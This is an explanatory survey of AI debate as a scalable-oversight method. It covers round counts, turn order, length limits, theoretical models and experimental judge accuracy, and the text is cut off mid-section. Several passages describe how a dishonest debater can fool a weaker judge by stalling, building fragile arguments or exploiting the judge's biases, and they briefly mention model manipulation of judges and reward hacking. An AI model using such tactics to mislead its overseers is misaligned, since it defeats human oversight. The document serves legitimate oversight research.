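# Rounds, turn order, simultaneous speech and length limits in AI debate experiments

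## What does a debate protocol fix, and what is measured?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do, or reasons less well, reads the arguments and picks an answer. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 to address what researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of giving a model accurate feedback on work that people cannot check themselves.

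Developers depend on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, observe that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training will produce a model that sounds truthful without necessarily being so. Debate adds an opposing expert to help the rater judge. Each debater has the same abilities as the other and a motive to expose the other's errors, so a claim that the opponent can refute in front of the judge no longer helps a debater win. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, express the hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the debate game (where neither debater gains by changing strategy alone), both debaters tell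 the truth as convincingly as they can.

The argument for debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This may not hold, because a false argument can be long and tangled, the honest debater may run out of space to refute it, and the judge may get confused. Much therefore depends on the protocol, the rules that set how often each debater speaks, in what order, at what length, with how much evidence, and how the debate is arranged for the judge to read. Theorists look for rules with provable guarantees, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues this work. Experimenters run debates between existing models, or between people, and measure how often the judge is right.

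### A debate about a short story

Much of the experimental work uses QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Contributors wrote the questions after reading the whole passage. The dataset suits debate because it lets an experimenter create a gap in knowledge between debaters and judge. The debaters receive the full story, while the judge receives only the question, two candidate answers and whatever the debaters write or quote.

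Michael and colleagues set up their debates in this way and chose science-fiction stories so that judges could not answer from general knowledge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues did the same with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of those limited to 45 seconds did. Each QuALITY question has four answers, of which they kept the correct one and the wrong one that annotators had rated the best distractor. The distractor has to be plausible because a model trained to be honest often gives up when it has to defend an obvious falsehood.

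One of their debates is about a story in which a boy called Eddie has a neighbour named Teena. The question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. Debater A is assigned the correct answer, that she joins Eddie on a prospecting hike where they find no radioactivity but enjoy a lunch together. Debater B has to argue that she joins him on a hike during which he teaches her about isotopes. Both models get the same instructions apart from the assigned answer, and the instructions don't reveal which answer is correct. Each model thinks in a private scratchpad, then writes an argument for a judge who cannot see the story. A string-matching tool checks every quotation against the text and marks it as verified or unverified, and the judge is told to trust only the verified ones.

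In the opening round, A quotes lines about searching for uranium and eating sandwiches, while B quotes Eddie's explanation of isotopes. In the second round, A objects that the explanation comes later, over dinner, and quotes Teena's mother asking what a radioisotope is. B meanwhile keeps describing the hike as a lesson, with more of Eddie's talk about uranium atoms. The two debaters wrote at the same time, so B had not yet read A's objection and was not evading it. B answers it in the third round, arguing that Teena learns throughout the story. The human judge chose A, with 85% confidence.

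### Rounds, order and limits

A turn is one uninterrupted contribution by one debater. A round is one turn by each debater, so the debate about Teena had three rounds and six turns. It was a simultaneous debate: each debater sees only the opponent's turns from earlier rounds. In a sequential debate the second speaker also sees the first speaker's turn from the current round. If A1 stands for debater A's turn in round 1, and so on, the two forms look like this:

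```
Turn being      What the debater has already read
written         Simultaneous         Sequential (A first)
----------------------------------------------------------
Round 1   A1    nothing              nothing
          B1    nothing              A1

Round 2   A2    A1 B1                A1 B1
          B2    A1 B1                A1 B1 A2

Round 3   A3    A1 B1 A2 B2          A1 B1 A2 B2
          B3    A1 B1 A2 B2          A1 B1 A2 B2 A3
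----------------------------------------------------------
Judge reads     A1 B1 A2 B2 A3 B3    A1 B1 A2 B2 A3 B3
```

(On QuALITY, both debaters also have the story, the question and the two answers throughout.) The judge reads six turns in either form, but the forms differ in which arguments the debaters can answer. In the simultaneous form, neither A3 nor B3 receives a reply. In the sequential form, only B3 goes unanswered, and debater A writes every turn with one fewer argument in view than B has in the same round. The human debates that Michael and colleagues ran mixed the two forms. Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, and then the judge, debater A and debater B took turns.

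Speaking order is which debater writes first within a round, and display order is whose argument the judge reads first. In a sequential debate the two normally match, since a reply makes little sense above the text it replies to. In a simultaneous debate nobody speaks first, but the judge still has to read one argument before the other. Kenton and colleagues (2024) placed the debater named Alice above the debater named Bob in every transcript, whichever form of debate they ran. Khan and colleagues instead had their model judges read each transcript twice, with the two sides swapped the second time. They could do this without rerunning the debate because they had kept the letters A and B, and the opponent's name, out of the debaters' prompts, so no argument referred to them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*,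 also swap the arguments within each round, in debates about scientific and technological developments. Swapping the order this way is called counterbalancing, and it guards against positional bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears.

A word limit caps the length of one turn. It keeps the judge's reading load constant and guards against verbosity bias, a judge's tendency to favour longer arguments regardless of merit. Models do not reliably write to a requested length, so experimenters need a way to enforce the limit. Khan and colleagues asked their debaters for 100 words, generated several candidates for each turn and rejected those under 70 or over 150 words. If too few candidates remained, they shortened an overlong one.

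A quote limit caps how much of the source text a debater may show the judge. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotation. Their stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could reveal at most about 1.8% of a story in each round. Without limits on quotation and the number of rounds, debaters could eventually quote the whole story, and the judge would no longer know less than they do, which the experiment depends on.

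The experimenter can fix the number of rounds in advance or let the judge decide when to stop. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide and penalized longer debates. They scored the judge by log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge whose p rises from 0.7 to 0.8 gains about 0.19, slightly less than the penalty for four more rounds. A judge who can continue the debate can usually also question the debaters. Khan and colleagues use the term "interactive debate" when the number of rounds is fixed but the judge may comment after each one.

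Another common choice, best-of-N sampling, concerns the debaters more than the rules. The experimenter generates N candidate arguments for a turn and keeps the one that a model rates most persuasive. Simultaneous turns complicate this, because the rating model needs an opposing argument for comparison and the opponent has not written one yet. Khan and colleagues instead used a stock sentence in which the opponent simply claims to be right.

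Most studies compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser, the consultant, argues alone for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half of the time. Consultancy represents a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater faces a single capable model and cannot tell whether it is being honest. Each round consists of one argument by the consultant and one statement by the judge. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both doubled the consultant's length limit to give the judge as much argument per round as in a debate. In what Khan and colleagues call static consultancy, a language model asks the questions and a person judges from the finished transcript.

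### The critique format

In all the debates described so far, the experimenter assigns each side an answer. One of the two answers is wrong by construction, and the judge starts from even odds. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues also studied open debate, a looser version in which one debater defends the answer the model itself chooses and the other has to argue the opposite side.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, depart further from assigned sides. They train a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. One player, the solver, writes a solution with a final answer, and the other, the critic, comments on it. The judge then decides whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Nobody tells the solver to defend a falsehood, so a wrong answer appears only when the solver makes a mistake,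 and the critic may face a solution with no errors. One version of the critic's prompt instructs it to confirm correct solutions and attack only material flaws, while another asks for the strongest available case against the solver.

Letters give the order of turns. In A the judge reads only the solution, in AB the judge also reads the critique, and in ABA the solver adds a rebuttal. The paper describes the step from AB to ABA as an additional debate round, although it adds only one turn, while an extra round of assigned-side debate adds two. Comparing the two formats therefore requires counting turns. ABA has three, and a three-round debate on QuALITY has six.

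Other settings also work differently in the critique format. Turns are always sequential, because a critic needs something to criticise, and the number of turns determines who speaks last (the critic in AB, the solver in ABA). The experimenters tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals and deducted reward from a player that exceeded them, but they did not limit the solution.

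### Models that discuss among themselves

"Multi-agent debate" usually refers to a different procedure, meant to get a better answer from a group of models. The models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and settle on a joint answer, often by majority vote. They are free to agree, and no weaker supervisor has to choose between them. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues listed translation, text assessment, mathematical reasoning and factual accuracy among the uses of this kind of debate, and distinguished it from their own work, which measures whether a weak judge reaches the right verdict.

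Some recent designs combine elements of both. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the weaker judge but drops the fixed sides. Its expert models first answer independently, then deliberate together to find the truth. Carro and colleagues keep two debaters with assigned answers, but in some of their experiments a panel of three to seven judges deliberates or votes after the debate, and the debaters have no vote.

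### Judge accuracy and win rate

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks the answer a given debater defended. Khan and colleagues average the win rate over both assignments of answers to debaters, so that no debater benefits from being given the easier side, and they compute judge accuracy from debates between two copies of the same model.

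A setting can change judge accuracy without changing each debater's win rate, or the reverse. Suppose debaters X and Y argue 100 questions, then argue them again with sides swapped. If the judge always finds the truth, accuracy is 100% and each debater wins half the debates. If the judge tosses a coin, accuracy falls to 50% on average, and each debater still wins about half. If the judge always prefers the longer argument and X always writes more, X wins every debate and accuracy is again 50%. A strict word limit could remove X's advantage without making the judge more accurate.

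Accuracy can also rise because a debater with the wrong answer concedes, which leaves the judge with an easy choice and makes the protocol look better than it is. For this reason, Khan and colleagues advise experimenters to tune debaters for persuasiveness, which they measure by converting win rates into Elo ratings like those used in chess. Win rates can also be calculated without an answer key. Irving and colleagues designed debate for situations where nobody has such a key and the judge's verdict is the only signal to train on.

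## Why would the number of turns, their order and their length matter in theory?

Theorists treat a debate as a game. They fix the rules and the judge, assume that both debaters play as well as possible, and work out which answer wins. From such a model they can calculate what an extra turn is worth, what the last speaker gains and how much the judge has to read. The results differ, mostly because each model describes the judge differently.

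### A move such that for every reply

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the human judge with an algorithm, H, that has to finish in polynomial time (its running time may grow with the length of the question, but not exponentially). Alone, H can settle only the questions it can work out within that time. One debater can help by supplying something that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a completed sudoku grid. H then accepts a claim if the debater has a move that passes its check. Once an opponent may reply, H accepts the claim only if the first debater has a move that passes the check whatever the opponent replies.

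| Turns | H accepts the claim if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | its own check passes | P |
| 1 | there is a move such that the check passes | NP |
| 2 | there is a move such that for every reply the check passes | Σ₂P |
| 3 | there is a move such that for every reply there is an answer such that the check passes | Σ₃P |
| as many as a polynomial in the question's length | the same alternation, continued | PSPACE |

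PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that each row contains problems the row above does not. If so, every added turn lets the same judge settle harder questions.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If the judge can rank any two destinations, two turns are enough, because Alice loses unless she opens with the best one. But Bali may have a flaw that the judge cannot see. In the third turn Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and in the fourth Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge would have felt sure of Bali after the second turn and of Alaska after the third. For this reason, a debate in their paper ends when a debater concedes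 that nothing more would change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels ready. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges could stop when they liked, so they could decide before hearing an argument that would have changed their minds.

The debate stays short because it follows one line of argument. Alice is not allowed to switch to Hawaii in the third turn, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska.

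A counting problem shows how the number of rounds needed grows with the size of the question. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are among the first 2²⁰ numbers (about a million), and how many of them are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some subtraction and test whether that number is prime. Doubling the range adds only one round. But with a limit of three rounds, the dispute would stop at a block of about 131,000 numbers, which the judge could not count, so the judge could accept a false total.

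Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect trained models to reach all of PSPACE. They also favor short statements because a misaligned model might try to manipulate the judge. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to succeed, so the opponent would have time to expose the attempt. In a debate with many statements, a person might understand any three consecutive statements out of a hundred and still lose track of the whole. A judge who sees only such a window loses no power in the formal model, but a human judge might well make more mistakes. To check whether a debate has run long enough, an experimenter can ask for the judge's opinion after successive statements. The debate isn't working if the judge's opinion still swings with each new statement at the end.

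### Revealing an image one pixel at a time

The same paper reports a small experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. Two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had four or six. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it found more likely. Neither player could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest player could pick misleading ones. For each image, the honest player had to beat all nine possible false digits. The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could query the judge freely, so their play came close to the optimal play that the theory assumes.

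| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, moving first | Honest player wins, moving second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 83.8% | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 87.4% | 90.4% | 88.9% |

Two more pixels raised the judge's accuracy by 11.2 points when the pixels were random and by 3.7 points when the players chose them. Letting opposing players choose the pixels raised accuracy more than adding pixels did. These results don't show how much the extra turns alone contributed, because each extra turn also added a pixel.

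Moving second helped the honest player by about three points. Irving and colleagues explain that the second player can always ignore the previous move and use whatever strategy would have won for the first player. The advantage was much larger in a version where the liar did not have to name a false digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong. In that version, moving second instead of first raised the honest player's win rate from 51.0% to 68.4% in four-pixel games and from 67.4% to 81.5% in six-pixel games. A liar who has committed to one answer cannot adapt it to the opponent's moves, so the order matters much less. Experiments with assigned answers impose this commitment from the start.

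When order does matter, the paper suggests three remedies. The debaters can speak simultaneously, which makes the game symmetric but perhaps noisier or harder to learn. They can debate twice, reversing the order the second time, but the judge then has to read twice as much. Or the judge can give the disadvantaged side extra points, as the second player gets in Go, though it is unclear how to get such fine-grained scores from a human judge.

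### When there are more facts than turns

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a judge who revises a belief as the debate goes on. In their "feature debates", the world is a long list of facts, some of which determine the answer to the question. Each debater reveals the true value of one fact per round, so the judge has learned 2N facts after N rounds. The judge starts from the true odds and uses the laws of probability to update them with these facts. A debater's reward depends on being closer than the opponent to the judge's final belief.

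If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, N rounds are enough, because either debater alone can reveal them all. If it depends on N + 1 facts, the judge can be as wrong as possible after N rounds.

For example, a debate might be about whether a ship is seaworthy. A ship is seaworthy only if it has passed three inspections, each with a 50% pass rate, and this one has passed all three. The honest debater reveals one pass per turn, while the opponent uses every turn to state true but irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the hull.

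| Rounds | Passes revealed | Judge's probability that the ship is seaworthy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

After two rounds, the judge has heard four true statements and reasoned perfectly, but still gives a 50% probability to an answer that is certainly true. If the ship had failed one inspection, the other side could have settled the question in a single turn. A limit on rounds therefore favours whichever answer needs fewer facts to support it. A dishonest debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey construct questions in which one side reveals an unlikely problem and the other needs one or more turns to reveal the equally unlikely fact that fixes it.

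Who speaks first makes no difference in the ship example, but it decides the winner when the question is whether an odd number of facts on a list are true and the judge expects nearly all of them to be false. Each true fact revealed flips the judge's answer, and each time the judge is confident that the remaining facts are false, so whoever reveals the last true one wins. Based on such cases, Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the speaking order and seeing whether the outcome changes. If optimal play leads the judge to 0.3 in one order and 0.7 in the other, at least one order gives an error of 0.2 or more, whatever the truth is. A debate can pass this test and still mislead, as the two-round debate about the ship does.

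The model gives better results when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Their weights then add up (on a logarithmic scale), the order makes no difference, and each debater plays the strongest remaining argument. A short debate can still mislead the judge if one side's case consists of many small points. Suppose one answer has ten arguments of weight 1 and the other has three of weight 2. All the arguments together favour the first answer by 10 to 6, but after three rounds the judge has heard 3 against 6. The first answer draws level in the sixth round and leads from the seventh. If the experimenter knows that the debaters play their strongest arguments first, they can stop early without changing the result once the trailing side can no longer catch up in its remaining turns.

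### Two arguments out of five

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, assume that turns are limited and look for the best debate rules under that limit. A listener has to choose between two outcomes, one favoured by debater A and the other by debater B. Each of five aspects supports one of the outcomes, which gives 32 possible cases, and the correct outcome is the one that at least three aspects support. Both debaters know all five aspects, but the listener has time for only two arguments, and debaters may cite only aspects that support their own side. For each procedure, Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of the 32 cases lead the listener to choose wrongly.

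If A speaks alone and any two arguments are enough to win, the listener errs in the ten cases where exactly two aspects support A. The listener does better by sorting the aspects into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and siding with A only if both arguments come from the same group. Whenever at least three aspects support A, two of them must share a group, so A never loses wrongly. A still wins wrongly in four cases, when the only aspects supporting A are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. No rule for a single speaker produces fewer errors.

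If A and B each cite one aspect at the same time, even the best rule gives the listener five wrong verdicts on average. One such rule places the aspects in a circle and lets B win only by naming a neighbour of the aspect that A names. Suppose aspects 1 and 2 support A and the other three support B. If A names 1, B needs to name 5, and if A names 2, B needs to name 3. B cannot know which one A will name, so both debaters have to guess, and the verdict is wrong half the time. This happens in ten cases, which makes five wrong verdicts on average.

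When A speaks first and B hears the argument before replying, the number falls to three. The listener uses this rule:

| A cites | B wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

A wins wrongly when only aspects 1 and 2, or only aspects 3 and 4, support A. A loses wrongly when only aspects 1, 3 and 5 support A, because B can use 2 and 4 to answer anything A says. The verdict is right in the other 29 cases. The rule works because the listener learns from what B fails to say. If A cites aspect 1 and B doesn't reply with aspect 2, then aspect 2 must support A as well, and A has a majority in seven of the eight cases where aspects 1 and 2 both support A.

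Under this rule, the order of two arguments can change the verdict. If a debater cites aspect 1 and the opponent replies with aspect 3, aspect 1 wins, but if 3 comes first and 1 is the reply, aspect 3 wins. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their example has a pair like this. So a listener who saw both arguments without knowing which came first would lose information.

They suggest that people already listen somewhat in this way. They asked 58 people to imagine arguing about which of two television channels is better. The opponent has just quoted an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and there is time to quote one report in reply, either Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% chose Wednesday's, although the two reports were equally good evidence. But such habits are a poor substitute for the full table. If the listener can only tell the aspects apart by group, and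 requires B to reply from the same group as A, the sequential debate produces seven wrong verdicts, compared with four for the single speaker with the same groups. The advantage of sequential debate in this example depends on the judge being able to apply a detailed rule.

### How little the judge has to read

Glazer and Rubinstein mention a procedure that makes no mistakes. A lists three aspects as supporting A, without proving any, and B wins by showing that one of the three supports B. The listener has to check at most one fact. A makes a complete claim instead of only citing evidence, and B can attack that claim at its weakest point.

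Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, build a general theory on a similar idea. They define debate query complexity as the fewest bits of the transcript and original input that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict. Suppose the answer comes from a calculation with s simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of each. Bob either accepts them all or names one that does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ s bits, and checks that step, which takes three more.

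For a calculation of a million steps, the judge then reads 23 bits. The debaters could instead work backwards from the answer, taking turns to choose which input to examine next, while the judge reads every move. If the longest chain of steps in the same calculation has 1,000 links, the judge may have to read 1,001 bits. So one very long turn followed by a short reply can leave the judge less to read than many short turns.

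Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for essentially every problem that debate can solve efficiently. When the judge's own reasoning is long, Alice writes that out too, and Bob points to an error in it. The number of bits the judge inspects then grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It cannot grow more slowly if the answer depends on the whole input, because a judge who inspects ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most 2^ℓ places. The paper estimates that the judge inspects around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That figure is optimistic, since the paper's bound also depends on the length of the judge's check. If that length is the square of the input's length, the bound is about 43. Changing who speaks first changes the number by at most one.

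The measure does not count the length of the transcript, which experimenters limit because their judges read all of it. A judge can rely on Bob's pointer instead only if the debaters know exactly how the judge reasons, because Alice has to write out the steps of that reasoning. Debaters do not know this about a human or a large language model, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such opaque judges among their open problems.

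These theoretical results also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the original theory, the honest debater had to be able to simulate an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest debater who can use exponentially many, but these protocols cover a narrower class of problems. A debater can still make a false argument whose flaw the opponent cannot find in any reasonable time.

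*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* deals with this by penalising fragile arguments, and its results quantify the downside of extra rounds. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob either objects that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, or picks one for the next round. Suppose Alice claims that most of the published papers on a subject support her, and puts the share at two-thirds. If she is wrong about the majority, at least a quarter of the papers she counts must be false examples, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by picking one at random. But if she claims only 50 papers out of 99, one false example could reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can instead win by objecting that her majority is this fragile.

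Bob's chances multiply across rounds, so a one in four chance per round leaves him one chance in 64 after three rounds. The debaters then have to repeat the debate a number of times proportional to 64, which is still far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom of a three-level tree with 99 branches at each point. The paper proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if the judge's opinion is available only as answers to individual questions. For debaters with limited computing power, more rounds therefore make harder questions accessible but also make errors harder to find.

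### Weaker debaters and biased judges

All these results depend on debaters who find the winning move whenever one exists. Experimenters mostly use language models that haven't been trained to debate. Carro and colleagues, for example, prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to argue both sides. They told each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its assigned position, because they feared that a model trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the opponent's view and express it in different words. Such a debater may waste an extra turn or fail to use the advantage of speaking last. Kovařík and Carey also expect the stronger of two imperfect debaters to win some debates from the weaker position, and a losing debater to complicate the debate on purpose in the hope of winning by luck.

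Judges also fall short of what the theory assumes. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. Carro and colleagues designed their experiments so that about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. They also cite 2026 theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, according to which systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win.

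The ship example shows how a judge's bias and a limit on rounds can make each other's effects worse. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that ships pass each inspection only one time in ten. After two rounds, the judge gives the ship a 1/10 probability of being seaworthy, while a judge with accurate expectations would give 1/2. After three rounds, both judges are certain because there are no facts left to guess.

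## Do more rounds make judges more accurate?

In theory, extra rounds help when a question needs more facts or replies than the debaters have had room for. Most researchers who tested this with people and language models found that rounds beyond the first one or two did not make judges more accurate. The debaters were people, or models that had been prompted but not trained to debate.

### Arguments written by people

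In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long passage to write convincing explanations, some for the correct answer to a question and some for a wrong one. Judges who had not read the whole passage then used the explanations to choose an answer. The explanations did not make the judges more accurate, but in another condition, short extracts that people had selected from the passage did. An explanation of a wrong answer can sound as good as an explanation of the right one, and a judge without the passage cannot check either.

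Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, because each side in a real debate can also reply. (What their papers call a "turn" is a round here, since both sides argue in it.) Judges were about as accurate with the arguments as without them. We can learn little from this about the value of a second round in general, because one round of these arguments had not helped judges either. The replies may have failed because they answered claims that the judges still could not check.

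### When the judge decides to stop

Michael and colleagues got a better result with verified quotations and a judge who decided when to stop. The judge lost 0.05 points for each extra round. Twelve of the nineteen participants were on New York University's debate team.

| Setting | Sessions | Average number of rounds | Judge accuracy | Bits gained per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% | 0.09 |
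| Human consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% | 0.01 |

The last column shows how much the judge learned. A judge gains one bit when the probability they give the correct answer doubles, for example from 50% to 100%. In human debates, the average gain of 0.09 bits per round exceeded the penalty of 0.05 per round. In the other three settings, the gain was smaller than the penalty, and judges would have scored better on average by declaring both answers equally likely at the start.

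Judges of GPT-4 debates were right 78% of the time but gained nothing per round. This can happen because the scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who starts at 50% and always finishes 95% sure gains 0.93 bits when right and loses 3.3 bits when wrong, so at 78% accuracy the gains and losses almost cancel out. Michael and colleagues found that judges in all four settings were overconfident when they were at least 90% sure.

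The researchers also read every human debate that the judge got wrong and tagged the causes. In 25% of these debates, the judge stopped after one round. The opening statements were simultaneous, so nobody had challenged either side's argument yet. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after switching to the other answer, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's new reasoning. Judges got about 24 of the 154 debates wrong, so these shares represent roughly six and two debates. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for another round in both situations, or increasing the reward for a correct verdict. They had also excluded questions that one or two sentences of the story could settle, which makes a quick verdict riskier.

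Early stopping is a plausible cause of these mistakes, but the tags cover only wrong verdicts. Other judges probably stopped after one round and were right, and without knowing how many, one can't tell whether a one-round verdict is less reliable than a three-round verdict. Comparing short and long debates would not show the effect of extra rounds either, because unsure judges are more likely to continue, so difficult questions end up with longer debates. To measure this effect, an experimenter has to set the number of rounds regardless of how the debate is going.

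### One to six rounds with model judges

Khan and colleagues tested this with language models as judges. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, with best-of-16 sampling, debated 400 QuALITY questions for up to six rounds. The judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed highly accurate as a judge in longer debates, while the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, fell significantly after the second round. Extra rounds also lengthen the transcript, so the decline could come from the added text as much as from the added exchanges.

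Despite these results, Khan and colleagues used three rounds in their other experiments. Three rounds was the fewest that allowed a reasonable amount of interaction, since a debater can criticise the opponent in round 2 and defend itself in round 3. It also let a human judge comment twice. They also wanted to avoid the early stopping that Michael and colleagues had seen.

In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy rose with more rounds. Khan and colleagues think that more questioning made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. Both the honest and the dishonest consultant became less persuasive in longer sessions. Accuracy is the average of how often the judge believes the honest consultant and how often the judge rejects the dishonest one, so it rises only if belief in the dishonest consultant falls more than belief in the honest one. For example, if the judge believes honest consultants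 90% of the time and dishonest ones 80% of the time, accuracy is 55%. If more questioning lowers these figures to 85% and 65%, accuracy rises to 60%.

Khan and colleagues surveyed their 21 human judges after the fourth in a series of experiments, and 16 replied. Seven (44%) said more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually decided after the first. Nine found longer arguments easier to judge. These answers are only opinions, and the variations that Khan and colleagues list for their human experiments cover prompts, models and word limits but not the number of rounds. People might therefore benefit from later rounds even though GPT-3.5-Turbo does not.

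### Does the wrong debater gain from extra rounds?

Khan and colleagues take the lack of improvement as a sign that the debater defending the wrong answer becomes more persuasive to model judges as rounds go on. But elsewhere in the paper, when GPT-4-Turbo rated the candidate arguments for each turn, ratings fell from round to round for the wrong answer and rose for the right one. They conclude that the debater defending the wrong answer finds it harder to convince a GPT-4-Turbo judge in later rounds.

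These two readings can't both be true of the same judge. In a debate between two copies of one model, judge accuracy is the win rate of the debater with the right answer. If accuracy stays level, as GPT-4-Turbo's did, neither side has gained, so there is no reason to think the wrong debater has improved. The wrong side wins more often only when accuracy falls, and only GPT-3.5-Turbo's clearly fell.

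A judge can be less accurate in longer debates even if the wrong side's arguments are no better. Suppose a judge is right in 80% of the debates it can follow and guesses, with a 50% chance of being right, in those it can't. If it can follow every short debate but can't follow 30% of the long ones, its accuracy falls from 80% on short debates to 71% on long ones, only because it guesses more often.

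The ratings also measure something different from the verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo rated each candidate with a stock sentence in place of the opponent's argument, whereas the judge reads both sides in full. Because the ratings are probabilities, the right debater's rating goes up if a judge becomes surer of answers it already had right, even though accuracy doesn't change. The wrong debater's candidates also varied more in quality than the right debater's, and keeping the best of 16 discards the poor ones. The typical candidate could get weaker from one round to the next while the argument the judge reads stays about as strong.

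So the ratings are consistent with GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy staying level across rounds, but they are evidence against the explanation Khan and colleagues give for it. They provide no evidence about GPT-3.5-Turbo, because Khan and colleagues collected ratings only from GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base's ratings may reflect a strong preference for one answer position.

### One round or three on nine tasks

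Kenton and colleagues tested the number of rounds on a wider range of questions, with 128 from each of nine datasets, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and four models of different strength served as judges. The standard debate had three rounds of simultaneous turns, and they found no significant effect on judge accuracy when they cut it to one.

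Debaters in a single simultaneous round cannot reply to each other, so all the replies came in the other two rounds. The comparison therefore suggests that replies added little that these judges could use, though the test could have missed a small gain. On one task with 128 questions, an accuracy of 75% has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points. For the five text-only tasks without a source article, which have 640 questions in total, the margin is about 3.4 points.

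Kenton and colleagues describe their result as consistent with that of Khan and colleagues, which is true of debates with a strong judge. But they found no significant effect of rounds on accuracy in consultancy, where Khan and colleagues had seen it rise. They also used a version of GPT-3.5 as a judge, the weak model whose accuracy had dropped in Khan and colleagues' longer debates. However, they tested only one and three rounds, while the earlier experiment went up to six, and their QuALITY sample was less than a third of the size.

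They also doubt that QuALITY is a good test of extra rounds. If accuracy doesn't rise after the first round, the opening statements may already give the judge enough information to answer the question, so neither debater needs to point out flaws in the other's argument. This objection is harder to make about their mathematics and logic tasks, where the judge has the whole question and needs help with the reasoning.

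### Two or four turns on school mathematics

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, varied debate length and turn style together. They used 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and had a model generate a plausible wrong answer to each. The judge was GPT-4o-mini. The debaters were stronger models from Anthropic and DeepSeek, some of which had a calculator.

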